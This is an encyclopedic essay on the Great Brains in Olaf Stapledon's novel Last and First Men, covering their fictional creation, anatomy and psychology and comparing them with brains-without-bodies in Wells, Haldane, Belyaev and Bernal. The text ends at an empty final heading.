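# The Great Brains in Olaf Stapledon's Last and First Men

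## The book, the Third Men and the plan for a super-brain

The Great Brains are a fictional human species in *Last and First Men: A Story of the Near and Far Future* (Methuen, October 1930), the first novel of the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950). Each is a living human brain the size of a building, grown in a laboratory by an earlier human species and kept alive by machinery inside a concrete tower. The Great Brains come to rule their makers, exterminate them, and finally design a successor species that destroys the Great Brains. The novel covers about two thousand million years and eighteen human species. Present-day humanity is the first and the Great Brains are the fourth, so Stapledon also calls them the Fourth Men.

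Stapledon wrote the book while earning part of his living as a lecturer in adult education. He had studied at Oxford, worked in the family shipping office at Port Said, driven ambulances on the Western Front with a Quaker unit, and taken a doctorate in philosophy at Liverpool in 1925 with a thesis on "Meaning". According to the University of Liverpool, he then taught philosophy for many years for its extramural department and for the Workers' Educational Association on Merseyside. He published *A Modern Theory of Ethics* the year before the novel. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Stapledon, Olaf*, that book already contains the ideas behind all his fiction, including that the fulfilment of a person's capacities is good in itself and that human faculties are hopelessly inadequate for discovering the truth. Both ideas are relevant to the Great Brains, a species whose makers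 sacrifice most of its capacities for the sake of one.

### The novel and its narrator

Stapledon always claimed that the book began with a vision of the future during a walk on the sea cliffs of North Wales, as his biographer recounts in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Robert Crossley* (2021). He then read widely in science and tried out his inventions on colleagues at the university. The book has few characters, and the novelist Matthew De Abaitua, in *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away*, describes its plot as a causal chain of civilisations rising and falling. Reviewers still liked it. Arthur C. Clarke, in *Last and first man of vision* (1995), a review for Times Higher Education, counts Hugh Walpole, Arnold Bennett and Winston Churchill among its early admirers.

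In the preface to *Last and First Men*, Stapledon (1930) calls the book "an essay in myth creation" and denies that he is prophesying. A true myth, he says, expresses the highest admirations possible within a culture, often tragically. He also asks that the imagination be disciplined and stay within what the culture of its day can believe. He thanks three Liverpool professors for help with the science but excuses them from blame for his "deliberate extravagances". The Great Brains are therefore closer to a trial of intellect, which people in 1930 admired, than to a forecast of what people will build.

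The narrator is one of the Last Men, the eighteenth species, who live on Neptune and face extinction. The narrator claims to be steering the "docile but scarcely adequate brain" of a contemporary English writer, who believes he is inventing the story. The narrator judges arguments and projects with nearly two thousand million years of hindsight, which affects how much weight a reader should give those judgements.

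The Fourth Men come early in this history. Their whole episode falls within chapters X and XI, which begin about forty million years in and, the narrator says, will cover a period more than three times as long. Chapter X, *The Third Men in the Wilderness* in the Standard Ebooks edition, introduces the makers and their quarrel over what to make. Chapter XI, *Man Remakes Himself*, follows the Great Brains from the earliest experiments to their destruction. The website HILOBROW serialised an excerpt in February 2026, the year the novel entered the public domain in the United States, and its first instalment, *Last and First Men (1)*, began at chapter XI.

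The Second Men, a large and unselfish species, come between present-day humanity and the makers of the Great Brains. They are preparing to redesign human nature when Martians invade. The war ruins both planets, and the human survivors spend some thirty million years in what the narrator calls a racial trance. The invaders, described in chapter VIII, *The Martians*, are clouds of ultramicroscopic organisms called Martian units, which sense and emit radiation and can therefore act together without nerves. The units that remain on Earth at first cause a lung disease, but by the end of chapter IX, *Earth and Mars*, they have become useful partners of certain mammals. The Great Brains later breed them into their own nerve tissue and that of their servants to make it "telepathic".

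### The Third Men and their vital art

The Third Men descend from Second Men whom the rising sea had cut off on an island continent in the former North Atlantic. They are little more than half as tall as their ancestors, with brown skin, red-gold hair, enormous mobile ears and lean hands with six fingers. Their natural lifespan is about sixty years, but they loathe decrepitude so much that most kill themselves before fifty.

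Unlike the Second Men, who were intellectual and theoretical, the Third Men are cunning and practical. Because they have twelve fingers, they count in base twelve. They are superb at calculation but never wonder what a number is, and they take up science to meet practical, artistic or religious needs. The narrator finds them "strangely devoid of curiosity", which is odd because they later build a mind that consists of little but curiosity.

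They have instead a gift for living things. They hunt, tame and breed animals, keep them as pets, and understand them with a sympathy that earlier species would have thought uncanny. They also enjoy hurting them, which they justify with the theory that pain is the most intense sensation and intensity is a kind of excellence, so a person who inflicts pain on an animal creates something excellent. The same individuals are both tender and cruel, and conflict between the two impulses has often led to war. Their religion draws on both impulses and regards man as God's eye and hand. It pictures God as a composite beast with an albatross's wings, a wolf's jaws and a deer's feet, but with human eyes, hands and sexual organs, holding the world between its hands and sometimes torturing it into perfection.

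At the height of their civilisation, the Third Men make an art of redesigning plants and animals as an act of worship. The narrator calls it "plastic vital art", or simply vital art. The early Third Men used selective breeding and crude operations on young animals and embryos. After many thousands of years of research, their most brilliant culture learns to alter the hereditary factors in the germ cell. This culture has no cities and wears clothes only for warmth. Everyone practises the art at some level, and the planet comes to resemble a huge zoological and botanical garden. At monthly and annual shows, people bring their newest deer, bears, ants or digestive microbes before the high priests, who judge them and consecrate the best.

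Vital art has two schools. The orthodox school, always the larger, works for harmony. It holds that each creature should be complete in itself, free of harmful relics from an earlier way of life, and suited to its place among the others. Under its strict rules, an artist may not reduce a higher type to a lower one, waste a type's capacities, or produce anything that thrives by destroying a type higher than itself.

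The rival school makes monsters. Some of its artists force incompatible features on one body. One of their creations is a flesh-eating mammal with feathered wings, which cannot fly and staggers about with its wings spread. Others develop a single capacity to its limit at the expense of the rest of the animal. They produce a bird that flies faster than any other but can neither feed nor reproduce, so its makers have to maintain it artificially.

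That bird foreshadows the Great Brains. Like the bird, a Great Brain will do one thing better than any earlier creature, depend on apparatus for everything else, and have no natural means of reproducing. The narrator never compares the two, but Stapledon uses similar wording for both. The monster-makers develop one capacity "at the expense of the harmony and welfare of the organism", and opponents of the super-brain will soon object to developing "one faculty at the expense of others". The two differ politically, because nobody proposes to put the bird in charge.

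The species has, however, already come close to that with human beings. One of its industrial civilisations ran smoothly for a quarter of a million years, then collapsed after trying to breed special human types for particular industrial jobs. In another age, a religion of music led parents to breed for musical sensitivity, and within a century this private habit had become a racial obsession. The new type suffered torture at the banality of a skylark's song, fell into trances at music it approved of and tended to murder people who performed music it disliked. Ordinary people adored these beings and gradually submitted to them, and they briefly ruled as a tyrannical caste until society broke down. As in much of the Great Brains' story, people breed others for one prized capacity, revere the product and give it power. Both disasters lie far in the past by the time of the vital art, with long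 ages of barbarism in between, and nobody in the later dispute mentions either.

### Three policies for remaking human nature

At first the Third Men apply their art to themselves only to make improvements that nobody could object to. They abolish inherited diseases, strengthen teeth, digestion and circulation, make childbirth painless, postpone senility and raise the general level of practical intelligence. Lovers court each other with details of their heredity. By the time bolder aims appear, a supreme council of priests and biologists governs the world and gives each person a place in society according to known inherited aptitudes. There is some abuse but little rebellion, because people trust the biology and nearly everyone is absorbed in creative work. All parties therefore accept the science and the project of remaking mankind, but they disagree about the goal.

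The orthodox view is that biologists should continue their existing work with greater enterprise and better coordination. They should perfect the human body on its present plan and improve memory, perception, intelligence and feeling almost beyond recognition, without introducing anything essentially new.

A party of believers in the afterlife asks for an addition. People in this culture believe that every living thing the Life God approves passes into a happier world at death. The party also holds that the two worlds can communicate, that the highest form of earthly life is the one that communicates best, and that the time has come for a fuller revelation. It proposes to breed expert mediums, called communicants, to guide this world with advice from the next world, and to strengthen the same powers in the average person. The orthodox agree, and the world state sets up institutions for the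 work.

In chapter XI of the Standard Ebooks text, the narrator reveals that the communicants produced by this breeding are not in contact with anyone. They are abnormally suggestible people who, in their trances, make up fantasies from the lore they learned as children. They are sluggish and dull when left to themselves but become intelligent and vigorous under suggestion, though they cannot criticise the suggestion itself. A state that runs its affairs on their sayings inevitably falls into chaos. The Great Brains later breed obedient servants from the communicants' descendants.

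The party that wants a super-brain starts from the principles of vital art and reasons as follows:

1. The Third Men have enhanced the noblest attributes of other organisms, and it is time to do the same for man.
2. What is most distinctive in man is intelligent manipulation, which depends on brain and hand.
3. Machines already outclass the hand, but nothing will ever outclass the brain.
4. Breeders must therefore work strictly for brain, that is, for the "intelligent coordination of behaviour".
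5. Machinery must take over every bodily function that it can perform, so that the organism can devote its whole vitality to building and using its brain.
6. The product will be "a man who is nothing but man". His makers can, if they like, ask him to find out the truth about immortality, and they "can safely surrender to him the control of all human affairs".

Much of this is orthodox doctrine. The harmonious school also wanted to bring out the best in each type and clear away its relics, and the brain party describes existing humanity as a bundle of relics with a glimmer of intelligence in precarious command. The party departs from orthodoxy when it moves from man's noblest attributes to his most distinctive one. The early chieftains of the Third Men boasted that their bears were the most bear-like of all bears, but those bears still had fur, teeth and appetites. The brain party wants to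 make the most human human by removing parts. This works only if those parts contribute nothing to thought except fuel and upkeep, which a pump could supply as well. No one in the party defends this assumption, and the Great Brains later conclude that it was wrong. Even the builders do not follow the argument fully, since they keep and enlarge the hands, which machines had supposedly outclassed.

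The party gives even less support for the word "safely". The first five steps concern what the super-brain will be able to do, but whether people can safely obey him depends on what he will want, which the party does not discuss. Its members also seem unsure who will be in charge afterwards. They say they will put the problem of immortality to him if they feel like it, as if he would work for them, but in the next sentence they hand everything over to him.

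Under the proposal, the builders are to develop the brain as far as possible and give it a body without any part that machinery could replace. The result should be able to give an answer about immortality to anyone who wants one, and should be a ruler to whom mankind can safely leave all its affairs. The proposal does not mention sympathy with the people he is to govern, respect for their religion or their animals, any way of taking control back, or curiosity. Its practical-minded supporters use "intelligence" to mean the coordination of behaviour.

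The governing caste strongly opposes the plan. The governors argue that even if it succeeded, it would produce "a most inharmonious being" whose nature broke every principle of vital aesthetics. They hold that man is essentially an animal, though a uniquely gifted one, and that his whole nature must develop together. Stapledon's narrator says that the governors were probably moved in part by fear of losing their authority, but that their arguments were cogent and most of the community agreed.

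The governors argue as art critics would, predicting that the creature will be a bad one. The narrator does not record them predicting that it will be dangerous. Their less creditable motive, the wish to keep their authority, comes closer to the danger, because surrendering all human affairs to one being would strip everyone of authority, including them. That selfish motive does not weaken their argument, and the narrator, who knows how things turned out, does not dispute it.

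The opponents win the debate, but a small group of the governors decides to carry out the project in secret and begins work in a remote corner of the planet. Later they try to persuade the world to approve, but they only divide it, and a few centuries of intermittent religious war follow. The breeders of communicants and the builders of the super-brain eventually settle in different regions, where each sect grows into a kind of nation with its own faith and crusading spirit. The two have little contact and no longer interfere with each other's experiments.

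## How a Great Brain was built and kept alive

The builders of the super-brain experiment for several thousand years before anything they make survives. Chapter XI of the Standard Ebooks text lists their four methods, which act at successive stages in the making of a human being:

1. selective breeding, which settles who the parents are
2. changes to the hereditary factors in germ cells, which the builders grow in the laboratory
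3. changes to the fertilised egg, also in the laboratory
4. changes to the growing body.

The Third Men already know most of this from practising vital art on deer and bears. The narrator mentions only briefly the first human results, which he calls "innumerable tragic abortions".

### The twelve-foot brain

The first promising creature begins as a carefully selected human egg. The builders fertilise it in the laboratory and reorganise much of it. As the embryo grows, they hold back the growth of its body and the lower organs of its brain, while strongly stimulating the cerebral hemispheres, the large folded upper part of the brain. They end up with a brain twelve feet across, with the shrivelled remains of a body on its underside.

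Only the arms and the six-fingered hands, which are those of the Third Men, develop fully. The builders make the arms anchor themselves at the shoulders in the masonry of the creature's house, which gives them something to pull and push against. The narrator first says that the arms and hands reach natural size and then that they are "very greatly enlarged and improved", and the two statements do not quite agree.

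Stapledon gives the width of this brain but no volume or weight, so the estimates here are this report's own. A sphere twelve feet (3.66 metres) across holds about 25,600 litres, the volume of some 19,000 present-day human brains at about 1.35 litres each. At roughly the density of water, it would weigh more than 25 tonnes. A real brain is longer than it is high and fairly flat underneath, so one twelve feet across at its widest would have a smaller volume than this sphere.

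The creature lives for four years. All goes well at first, but in his second year he begins to suffer severe pain and to show signs of mental derangement. His "devoted foster-parents", as the narrator calls the builders, cannot help him, and he gradually goes insane and dies. The narrator attributes this to the weight of the creature's brain and failures in the chemical regulation of his blood.

Both are plausible ways for such a creature to die. In *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011), the philosopher Thompson and the neuroscientist Cosmelli work out what it would take to keep a brain alive outside a body. It would need a protective container full of liquid, because a brain in a skull floats in fluid, and a blood supply that constantly adjusts to the activity in each part of the tissue. They argue that without this adjustment, even slight departures from chemical balance would be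 fatal. Stapledon mentions no fluid for the twelve-foot brain to float in, and its blood chemistry fails.

### The turret

Four hundred years of failed attempts follow before the builders produce the first true individual of the fourth human species. He has the same general plan as his predecessor but much more efficient machinery. The builders have also adjusted his mechanisms of growth and decay so carefully that they expect him to be immortal.

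The main change is in the shape of the brain. The builders put up a round building, the brain turret, divided by partitions that radiate from a central space and are covered with pigeonholes. Using a technique that takes centuries to develop, they induce the cells of the embryonic brain to spread outwards into the pigeonholes instead of folding into hemispheres. The finished turret is made of ferroconcrete and is about forty feet in diameter. A door and a passage lead to the centre, and more passages run from there between tiers of what the narrator calls little cupboards, so an attendant can walk about inside the brain.

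The narrator does not say why the builders chose this arrangement, but it would deal with both causes of the earlier death. Tissue on separate shelves does not bear the weight of the tissue above it. Tubes of glass, metal and a kind of vulcanite carry blood and chemicals to every part of the system, and attendants can reach each cupboard if something goes wrong. The arrangement probably makes the brain slower, since signals between distant parts have further to travel, though Stapledon does not mention this.

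The volume of the new brain is unknown, because Stapledon does not give the turret's height or say how much of its interior the passages, tubes and partitions take up.

The following parts perform the functions of a body. The novel describes most of them in its account of the twelve-foot brain, whose general plan the builders kept.

| Natural part or function | What a Great Brain has |
|---|---|
| Skull | The ferroconcrete turret |
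| Heart | An electric pump that regulates itself |
| Digestive organs and glands | A chemical factory that puts materials into the blood and takes out waste |
| Lungs | A great room full of oxidising tubes, with an electric fan that drives a constant wind through them |
| Body heat | Electric radiators that warm every cupboard and the channels of the nerve fibres |
| Throat and mouth | Artificial speech organs, which use air from the same fan |
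| Eyes | Two huge eyes on flexible stalks five feet long |
| Ears | Ears that extend on stalks |
| Smell and taste | One chemical sense that can tell apart almost all compounds and elements |
| Touch | The fingers only, which feel pressure, warmth and cold with great subtlety |

The voice is an example of how the builders join nerve to machine. Natural nerve fibres from the brain's speech centres stimulate electrical controls, which shape air from a fan into the same sounds the nerves would have produced with a living throat and mouth.

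The builders, who equip the Brain above all for laboratory work, treat sight and hearing differently because they want more from them than a natural body provides. They make the optic nerves grow out along the stalks and alter the eye so that its lens can move aside at will. A telescope or microscope can then take the lens's place, directly against the bare retina. The nerve endings of the ear can likewise touch artificial resonators, or pick up the rhythms of tiny organisms directly.

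They also tried to eliminate pain but failed. Stapledon does not say where the pain comes from. Brain tissue has no pain receptors, so the most likely sources are the brain's membranes and blood vessels, the hands, and the remnant of the body.

### How long he takes to grow up

| Time since the start | Stage |
|---|---|
| 8 years | The brain fills its turret and has the mind of a newborn baby |
| Nearly 50 years | He thinks at the level of a bright adolescent |
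| Within 10 more years | He has learned all that the Third Men can teach him |

The foster-parents find the Great Brain's development dishearteningly slow. Their species is short-lived, and few of the adults who started the work can have lived to see it finished. The state sets up a department for his nurture and education, and keeps a large staff of learned people ready to answer his questions and help with his experiments.

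Once the Great Brain matures, he overtakes all the learned people within a few years. He sees that much of their wisdom is folly, and they become his clerks, bottle-washers and errand-boys. He can also match the best of them in handiwork, a high standard in a species of gifted manipulators. He cannot leave the turret, so hundreds of servants travel the planet to bring him information and specimens.

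### Why "disembodied" is only partly right

Brains and heads kept alive on apparatus had appeared in fiction before 1930, and the scientist J. D. Bernal had published a design for one in 1929. The Great Brains resemble these, but commentators on the novel tend to describe them as having bodies of some kind. EBSCO's reference entry, *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*, gives the Fourth Men immobile, vestigial bodies that are partly mechanical. In *Posthumanism and Transhumanism in Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*, the literary scholar Boyarkina (2025) puts the word "bodies" in quotation marks and compares these bodies to factories that keep the huge brain working.

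A Great Brain is only partly disembodied. It has no trunk or legs, has almost no internal organs, and cannot move from its place, but it has working hands, senses sharper than anyone else's, and some living flesh on the underside of the brain. It can feel pain, and it feels faint when its blood runs short of nutrients. It needs a steady supply of power and food. Most of the later Great Brains draw their electricity through cables from underground generating stations, and people have to bring food to the digestion plants, a weakness that rebels later try to exploit.

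Thompson and Cosmelli would go further and call the turret a body. They point out that a living brain is always spontaneously active and that its needs change with that activity, so an outside operator could not keep up. The apparatus would have to respond to the brain automatically, and the brain would have to help regulate the apparatus. Such a system would be as flexible as an organism, so any vat that worked would be a surrogate body. Stapledon's turret only partly fits this description. The pump regulates itself, but thermometers, dials and pressure gauges show "every physical change" to attendants, who presumably make many of the adjustments by hand.

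The two authors use this argument to support a stronger and more disputed claim, that the physical basis of consciousness includes the living body as well as the brain. The philosopher Ned Block, whom they criticise, holds that this basis includes nothing outside the brain. He thinks the body causes experiences, but that a brain in the right state would have the same experience however it reached that state. The party that proposed the super-brain assumed something close to Block's position, since it saw the body as a set of services that machinery could take over. The Great Brain's survival is consistent with either view, because the Brain has had a surrogate body from the start.

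The surrogate is poor at sending signals back to the brain. Thompson and Cosmelli quote the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who thinks a brain can't have a normal mind without the kind of signals a body sends. Those signals include the bodily changes that the brain itself sets off when it judges something good or bad. A Great Brain has no stomach that could tighten when it meets a threat. The only bodily signals Stapledon mentions are pain, faintness and what the fingers feel, and the creature's mind is far from normal.

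### What the builders left out of the mind

According to the narrator, the first Great Brain retains only two instincts: curiosity and "constructiveness", the impulse to make things. Colder responses partly replace several of the others. The Great Brain does not feel fear, but he is cautious about anything that might damage him and interrupt his research. He does not get angry, but he is immovable when anyone opposes him. He feels faint instead of hungry or thirsty. When his closest servants sacrifice themselves for him, he feels approval but not gratitude. Sex, tenderness and group feeling are absent.

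The narrator says the Great Brain lacks tenderness and group feeling because he is "without the bowels of mercy". "Bowels of mercy" is an old phrase for compassion, from a time when people located pity in the gut, and the Great Brain also has no actual bowels.

Readers in 1930 could have found a very similar list in a standard textbook, McDougall's *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, first published in 1908. It lists what McDougall considers the principal human instincts, most of them with a matching emotion. They include curiosity, construction, flight (with fear), pugnacity (with anger), the parental instinct (with tender emotion), sex, the search for food, and the gregarious instinct that makes people uneasy alone. Everything the Great Brain keeps or lacks has a counterpart there. This does not show that Stapledon worked from the book, and he leaves out some of its entries, including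 disgust and the urge to collect things.

McDougall's theory helps to explain why the builders could not have produced a mind of pure reasoning. He argues that instincts drive all thought, even thought that seems passionless, and he compares a person without them to a clock without its mainspring. A super-brain with no instincts would therefore do nothing. The builders had to leave it some drive, and McDougall credits curiosity with most disinterested intellectual work.

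He also thought that much the same things trigger curiosity and fear. Something a little strange attracts an animal, and something very strange frightens it away, so a horse will approach an old coat on the ground and then bolt from it. An animal with too much curiosity would probably die early. The Great Brain feels the attraction but not the fright, so only deliberate caution holds him back. He intensely enjoys using his hands, but almost everything he does with them is to find something out. The narrator calls him "a huge bump of curiosity equipped with most cunning hands".

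The way the embryo was grown probably explains the missing emotions. In a footnote, McDougall suggests that the emotional core of each instinct probably lies in the basal ganglia, masses of nerve cells deep beneath the brain's folded surface. If so, builders who held back the growth of the lower brain and fed the hemispheres would get a creature with great intelligence and very little emotion. Stapledon evidently had a similar connection in mind, because the Great Brains later trace their defects to a shortage of "body and lower brain tissues".

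This explanation doesn't account for the Great Brain's curiosity. Curiosity is an instinct too, and on McDougall's theory its emotional core should be in the same place as the others, so damage to the lower brain should have weakened it along with fear and tenderness. Stapledon never says why it survived. The builders may have spared it on purpose, but they did not ask for curiosity in their proposal, and their species has hardly any.

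According to more recent research that Thompson and Cosmelli summarise, parts of the lower brain such as the thalamus and the brain stem are crucial to being conscious at all. A real embryo with those parts badly stunted might grow into a huge brain that never became conscious. The novel can avoid this only because the builders restrict the growth of the lower organs rather than removing them.

### The second generation

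For about three thousand years the first Great Brain is the only one. He then decides to make others, because he needs colleagues of his own intelligence for deeper research. From this point the Fourth Men design themselves, and the Third Men carry out their instructions.

He designs turrets and factories like his own, with many improvements, and has them built in various parts of the world. He sends each one a cell from his vestigial body, with directions for growing it into a new individual. His descendants are clones in present-day terms, but they differ a good deal because he fits each one for a particular place and task. He also has his servants perform major operations on him so that he too can have a larger plan and the new abilities.

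A Great Brain's most important new ability is a direct sense of radiation. This comes from a specially bred strain of Martian units that lives permanently inside every cell of the brain as part of it.

He also equips each brain with a powerful wireless transmitter, which would let brains on different continents keep in touch. Martian units can already send and receive signals, but according to chapter VIII of the Standard Ebooks edition, a single unit's radiation is very feeble, and even a great system of units has a considerable but limited range. The same chapter compares earthly nerves to telephone wires and the Martian units to a crowd of mobile wireless stations. The new Great Brains have both systems, with nerve fibres inside each turret and radio between turrets.

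Stapledon puts "telepathic" in quotation marks when he describes this contact because it works by physical signals. He was also interested in telepathy itself. Boyarkina found diary entries about meetings of a group that studied it, and she notes that people at the time regarded it as a scientific idea. Radio contact could unite a whole Martian population in one mind. Stapledon describes no such union among the Great Brains, who exchange information but remain separate individuals.

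The Great Brains eventually number about ten thousand. The astronomers among them occupy the highest mountains, with vast observatories whose instruments are partly artificial and partly outgrowths of their own brains. Others, adapted to heat, live deep underground to study the forces inside the planet, and stay in contact with the astronomers. Others live in the tropics and the Arctic, in forests and deserts, and on the ocean floor. A hundred live in a group of large buildings in the homeland, around the original Great Brain. The Third Men grow the food, tend the cattle and manufacture everything the ten thousand need.

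## Brains without bodies before 1930, and what Stapledon had read

For nearly forty years before Stapledon published his novel, writers had been imagining brains that outgrow or outlive their bodies. H. G. Wells used the idea in an 1893 essay and in two novels, and by 1929 a young physicist was discussing it as a future possibility for surgeons. It is hard to establish how much of this Stapledon knew, because he seldom named his sources.

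### Wells's essay and his Martians

H. G. Wells's essay "The Man of the Year Million" appeared in the Pall Mall Gazette on 6 November 1893, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Wells, H G*. According to Jay's *Man of the Year Million*, Wells took his main idea from the biologist T. H. Huxley's account of evolution and predicted that people would develop "a larger brain and a slighter body".

Wells (1898) summarised the essay himself five years later in *What We Saw From the Ruined House*, the second chapter of Book Two of *The War of the Worlds*. The narrator attributes it to a writer with a foolish, facetious tone. In his summary, machines will eventually replace the limbs, and chemistry will replace digestion. Hair, teeth, ears, chin and the external nose will become useless, and natural selection will gradually reduce them. Only the brain is strictly necessary, but the hand also has a strong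 claim to survive as the brain's teacher and agent, so hands will grow larger while the rest of the body dwindles.

The Third Men who want a super-brain make much the same argument from the brain and the hand. Wells's forecast may also explain why they enlarge the creature's hands, since his argument implies large hands and theirs does not.

The Martians in the novel match the essay's prediction. Each is a round head about four feet across, most of it brain, with sixteen slender tentacles that an anatomist has named the hands. The Martians have no digestive organs and inject themselves with the blood of living animals, usually people. They never sleep, have no sex and reproduce by budding. They wear different machines as people wear clothes, and the narrator is convinced that they exchange thoughts without physical means.

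The narrator thinks the Martians may descend from beings not unlike ourselves, whose brains and hands developed at the expense of the rest of the body. He reasons that without the body the brain would become "a mere selfish intelligence, without any of the emotional substratum of the human being". Part of his reason, given earlier, is that digestion affects people's nerves and makes them happy or miserable depending on the state of their livers. A creature with no digestion would escape such moods.

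This is the closest earlier statement of what goes wrong with the Great Brains, and it comes from a book that Stapledon said he had read. Stapledon also ties feeling to the gut, in his phrase about the "bowels of mercy", but he doesn't follow Wells on selfishness. In the Standard Ebooks text of chapter XI, the Great Brains care nothing for other people, but each could almost be said to value even himself only as an instrument of knowing. Many of them sacrifice their sanity for research, and some their lives, whereas Wells's Martians want food and territory.

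The two stories also differ in how the brains come about and how they end. The Martians evolved, so no earlier species planned them or hoped for anything from them. Earthly bacteria kill them, and Wells never suggests that their way of thinking has failed.

### The Grand Lunar

In *The First Men in the Moon* (Wells, 1901), the enlarged brain is partly a product of education. The chapter *The Natural History of the Selenites* describes the moon's insect-like inhabitants through radio messages from Cavor, a stranded scientist. Training and surgery fit each Selenite for one occupation. If he is to be a mathematician, his teachers discourage every other interest, and the mathematical parts of his brain grow while his limbs, heart and digestive organs shrink. He comes to laugh only when he discovers a paradox, and his deepest emotion comes from working out a new computation.

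Selenites have no bony skull to stop the brain from growing. Some of the greatest scholars are too large to walk, so porters carry them about in tubs. Messengers, attendants and bearers serve them as extra muscles and tentacles. The moon has no books, because the scholars hold all its knowledge in their brains. The Grand Lunar, who rules this society, has a braincase many yards across, with tiny eyes and a shrivelled body beneath it. Servants hold him up and spray his brain to keep it cool while he questions Cavor about the Earth.

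The Grand Lunar resembles a Great Brain more closely than the Martians do. He is enormous, nearly helpless and full of questions, and he rules a world but depends on servants to keep his brain working. The builders of the Great Brain's turret also overcome the limit that a skull places on brain size, by making a larger skull out of concrete. But the Selenites specialise everyone, so that even porters and herdsmen are as narrow as the mathematicians and apparently content, whereas the Third Men who serve the Great Brains still have a religion and affections of their own.

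*H. G. Wells and the Evolution of the Mad Scientist* traces the over-evolved brain back to the vivisector in *The Island of Dr. Moreau* (1896), who has an ordinary body. It argues that from Moreau to the Martians and the Selenites, brains grow larger and bodies more useless, while emotion fades and conscience almost disappears. The first Great Brain is built like the Grand Lunar and experiments on animals with as little regard for their pain as Moreau has.

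It is uncertain whether Stapledon had read about either character. His biographer, Robert Crossley, told the Science Fiction Book Club that Stapledon, in his first letter to Wells in 1931, acknowledged reading only two of the scientific romances, *The War of the Worlds* and the short story "The Star". Reviewers had been comparing him with Wells, and he was explaining why he had not acknowledged a debt, so he had some reason to keep the list short. He added that nobody records a debt to the air everyone breathes. Wells replied that the novel owed nothing to his writings and that he wished it did, but he could not know what Stapledon had read.

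In *Kindred Spirits*, a review of Crossley's 1994 biography, Philmus is suspicious of Stapledon's claim that he knew almost no science fiction when he wrote *Last and First Men*. Stapledon had enjoyed Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* as a boy, and Philmus thinks it unlikely that he looked at nothing else of the kind. Fowler Wright, Stapledon's patron as a poet, was publishing science fiction in the 1920s. These are reasons to distrust Stapledon's claim, but they do not show that he had read *The First Men in the Moon*. Crossley believes that Wells's political and utopian books mattered more to Stapledon than the romances did.

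### Haldane and Belyaev

Nobody in Wells sets out to make a new human species, but Stapledon could have found that idea in the work of the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future* (1924) predicts that people will grow human embryos outside the womb, a process called ectogenesis, and use it to choose what later generations will be like. The literary scholar Sherryl Vint, whom Boyarkina quotes, says that Stapledon drew on *Daedalus* for every species in the novel that its predecessors deliberately engineer, from the Fourth Men to the Ninth.

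The evidence is better for Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment", because Stapledon owned the collection that contains it, *Possible Worlds* (1927). In the essay, human beings breed a new type of person to colonise Venus. The colonists have an added sense that responds to radio waves, through which the community can speak to every individual at any moment. Crossley calls the essay a rich source of ideas for *Last and First Men*. But early in 1931 Stapledon wrote to Haldane's sister, the novelist Naomi Mitchison, that he disagreed with many of Haldane's projections and thought them "unjustified".

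Stapledon could have taken the laboratory, the altered germ cells and perhaps the radio sense from Haldane, but not the giant brain, because the people Haldane imagines still have bodies.

The Soviet writer Alexander Belyaev published *Professor Dowell's Head* in 1925. An unscrupulous former assistant keeps a scientist's severed head alive on apparatus and exploits its knowledge. C. S. Lewis later used a similar situation for other purposes. Boyarkina cites the book as a sign that the idea of a brain living without its body was circulating at the time, but her evidence does not support a stronger claim. Wells admired the story and met Belyaev, but Stapledon first wrote to Wells after his own novel was published. Dowell is also the opposite of a Great Brain in most respects. He is an ordinary man who remembers having a body, and the person who runs the machinery has power over him.

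### Bernal's mechanised man

The most detailed parallel is in a work of non-fiction, J. D. Bernal's *The World, The Flesh and The Devil* (1929). Bernal was a physicist in his twenties, and in this, his first book, he tried to predict how people would overcome the forces of nature, then the limits of their own bodies, and finally their desires and fears. The chapter on the body, "The Flesh", is the one that resembles Stapledon's chapter XI.

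Bernal argues that modern machinery and chemistry have made much of the body useless. He calls a civilised worker's limbs "mere parasites" that use nine-tenths of the energy in the food. Doctors and eugenists may produce healthy people who live to 120, he says, but they will not have changed the species. He prefers surgery to altering the germ plasm, Haldane's favourite method, which he finds slow and limited by what flesh and blood can do.

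Bernal imagines that an eminent physiologist will one day break his neck, or wear out his body's cells, and have to choose between his body and his life. A brain supplied with fresh blood would still be alive and able to think, and Bernal notes that experimenters have already done this with a dog. A brain cut off from the world would be as good as dead, so surgeons would connect its nerves to instruments that send and receive electrical signals. If the result were tolerable, living this way could become the normal second stage of human life.

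The table compares this mechanised man with a Great Brain.

| Feature | Bernal's mechanised man | Stapledon's Great Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | A short, rigid cylinder, in which fluid circulates over the brain at an even temperature | A heated concrete turret, with no mention of fluid |
| Heart, lungs and digestion | One automatic system, perhaps partly made of living organs | An electric pump, a room of oxidising tubes and a chemical factory |
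| Eyes | They look into an optical box and switch between periscopes, telescopes, microscopes and television | The lens moves aside so that instruments can act directly on the retina |
| Smell and taste | Chemical organs outside the case, less emotional than the natural ones | A single chemical sense |
| Limbs | A set of appendages like a crustacean's, from fine manipulators to strong levers | Two enlarged human hands |
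| Maintenance | Mostly by organs that the brain itself controls | By attendants |
| Links between minds | Electrical, by wire or wireless, until several minds work as one | By wireless, between minds that remain separate |
| Layout of the brain | In the distant future, separate groups of cells spread over a considerable space | Cells in pigeonholes throughout a fixed building |

Some of these resemblances count for less than others. Any writer who removes the body has to replace the heart, lungs and digestion, so two writers could easily arrive at that independently. Stapledon could have found thought transference in Wells and a radio sense in Haldane. The fluid is a difference, and it counts against the idea that Stapledon worked with Bernal's chapter open in front of him, since fluid would have supported the first, overweight brain.

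The similarities in the eyes and the layout of the brain are harder to explain away. Bernal and Stapledon both make the eye an attachment point for interchangeable scientific instruments, and both spread the brain's parts out. Bernal adds that such a brain could not move about, which would not matter because its senses would reach so far, and that people could replace its cells with synthetic ones and make it practically eternal. The turret brain is also immobile and meant to live for ever. Neither Wells nor Haldane has anything like this. Still, a writer who wanted a brain too big for any skull might well have thought of putting it on shelves without reading Bernal.

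Bernal and Stapledon start the process at different stages of life. Bernal's subject is born in one of Haldane's ectogenetic factories, but then spends 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making. After that he goes through a stage that Bernal compares to a chrysalis, and learns to use his new organs. He takes a lifetime of bodily memories into the cylinder. The Great Brain is grown from an egg and has no such memories, and in this respect his builders are closer to Haldane.

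### Did Stapledon read Bernal in time?

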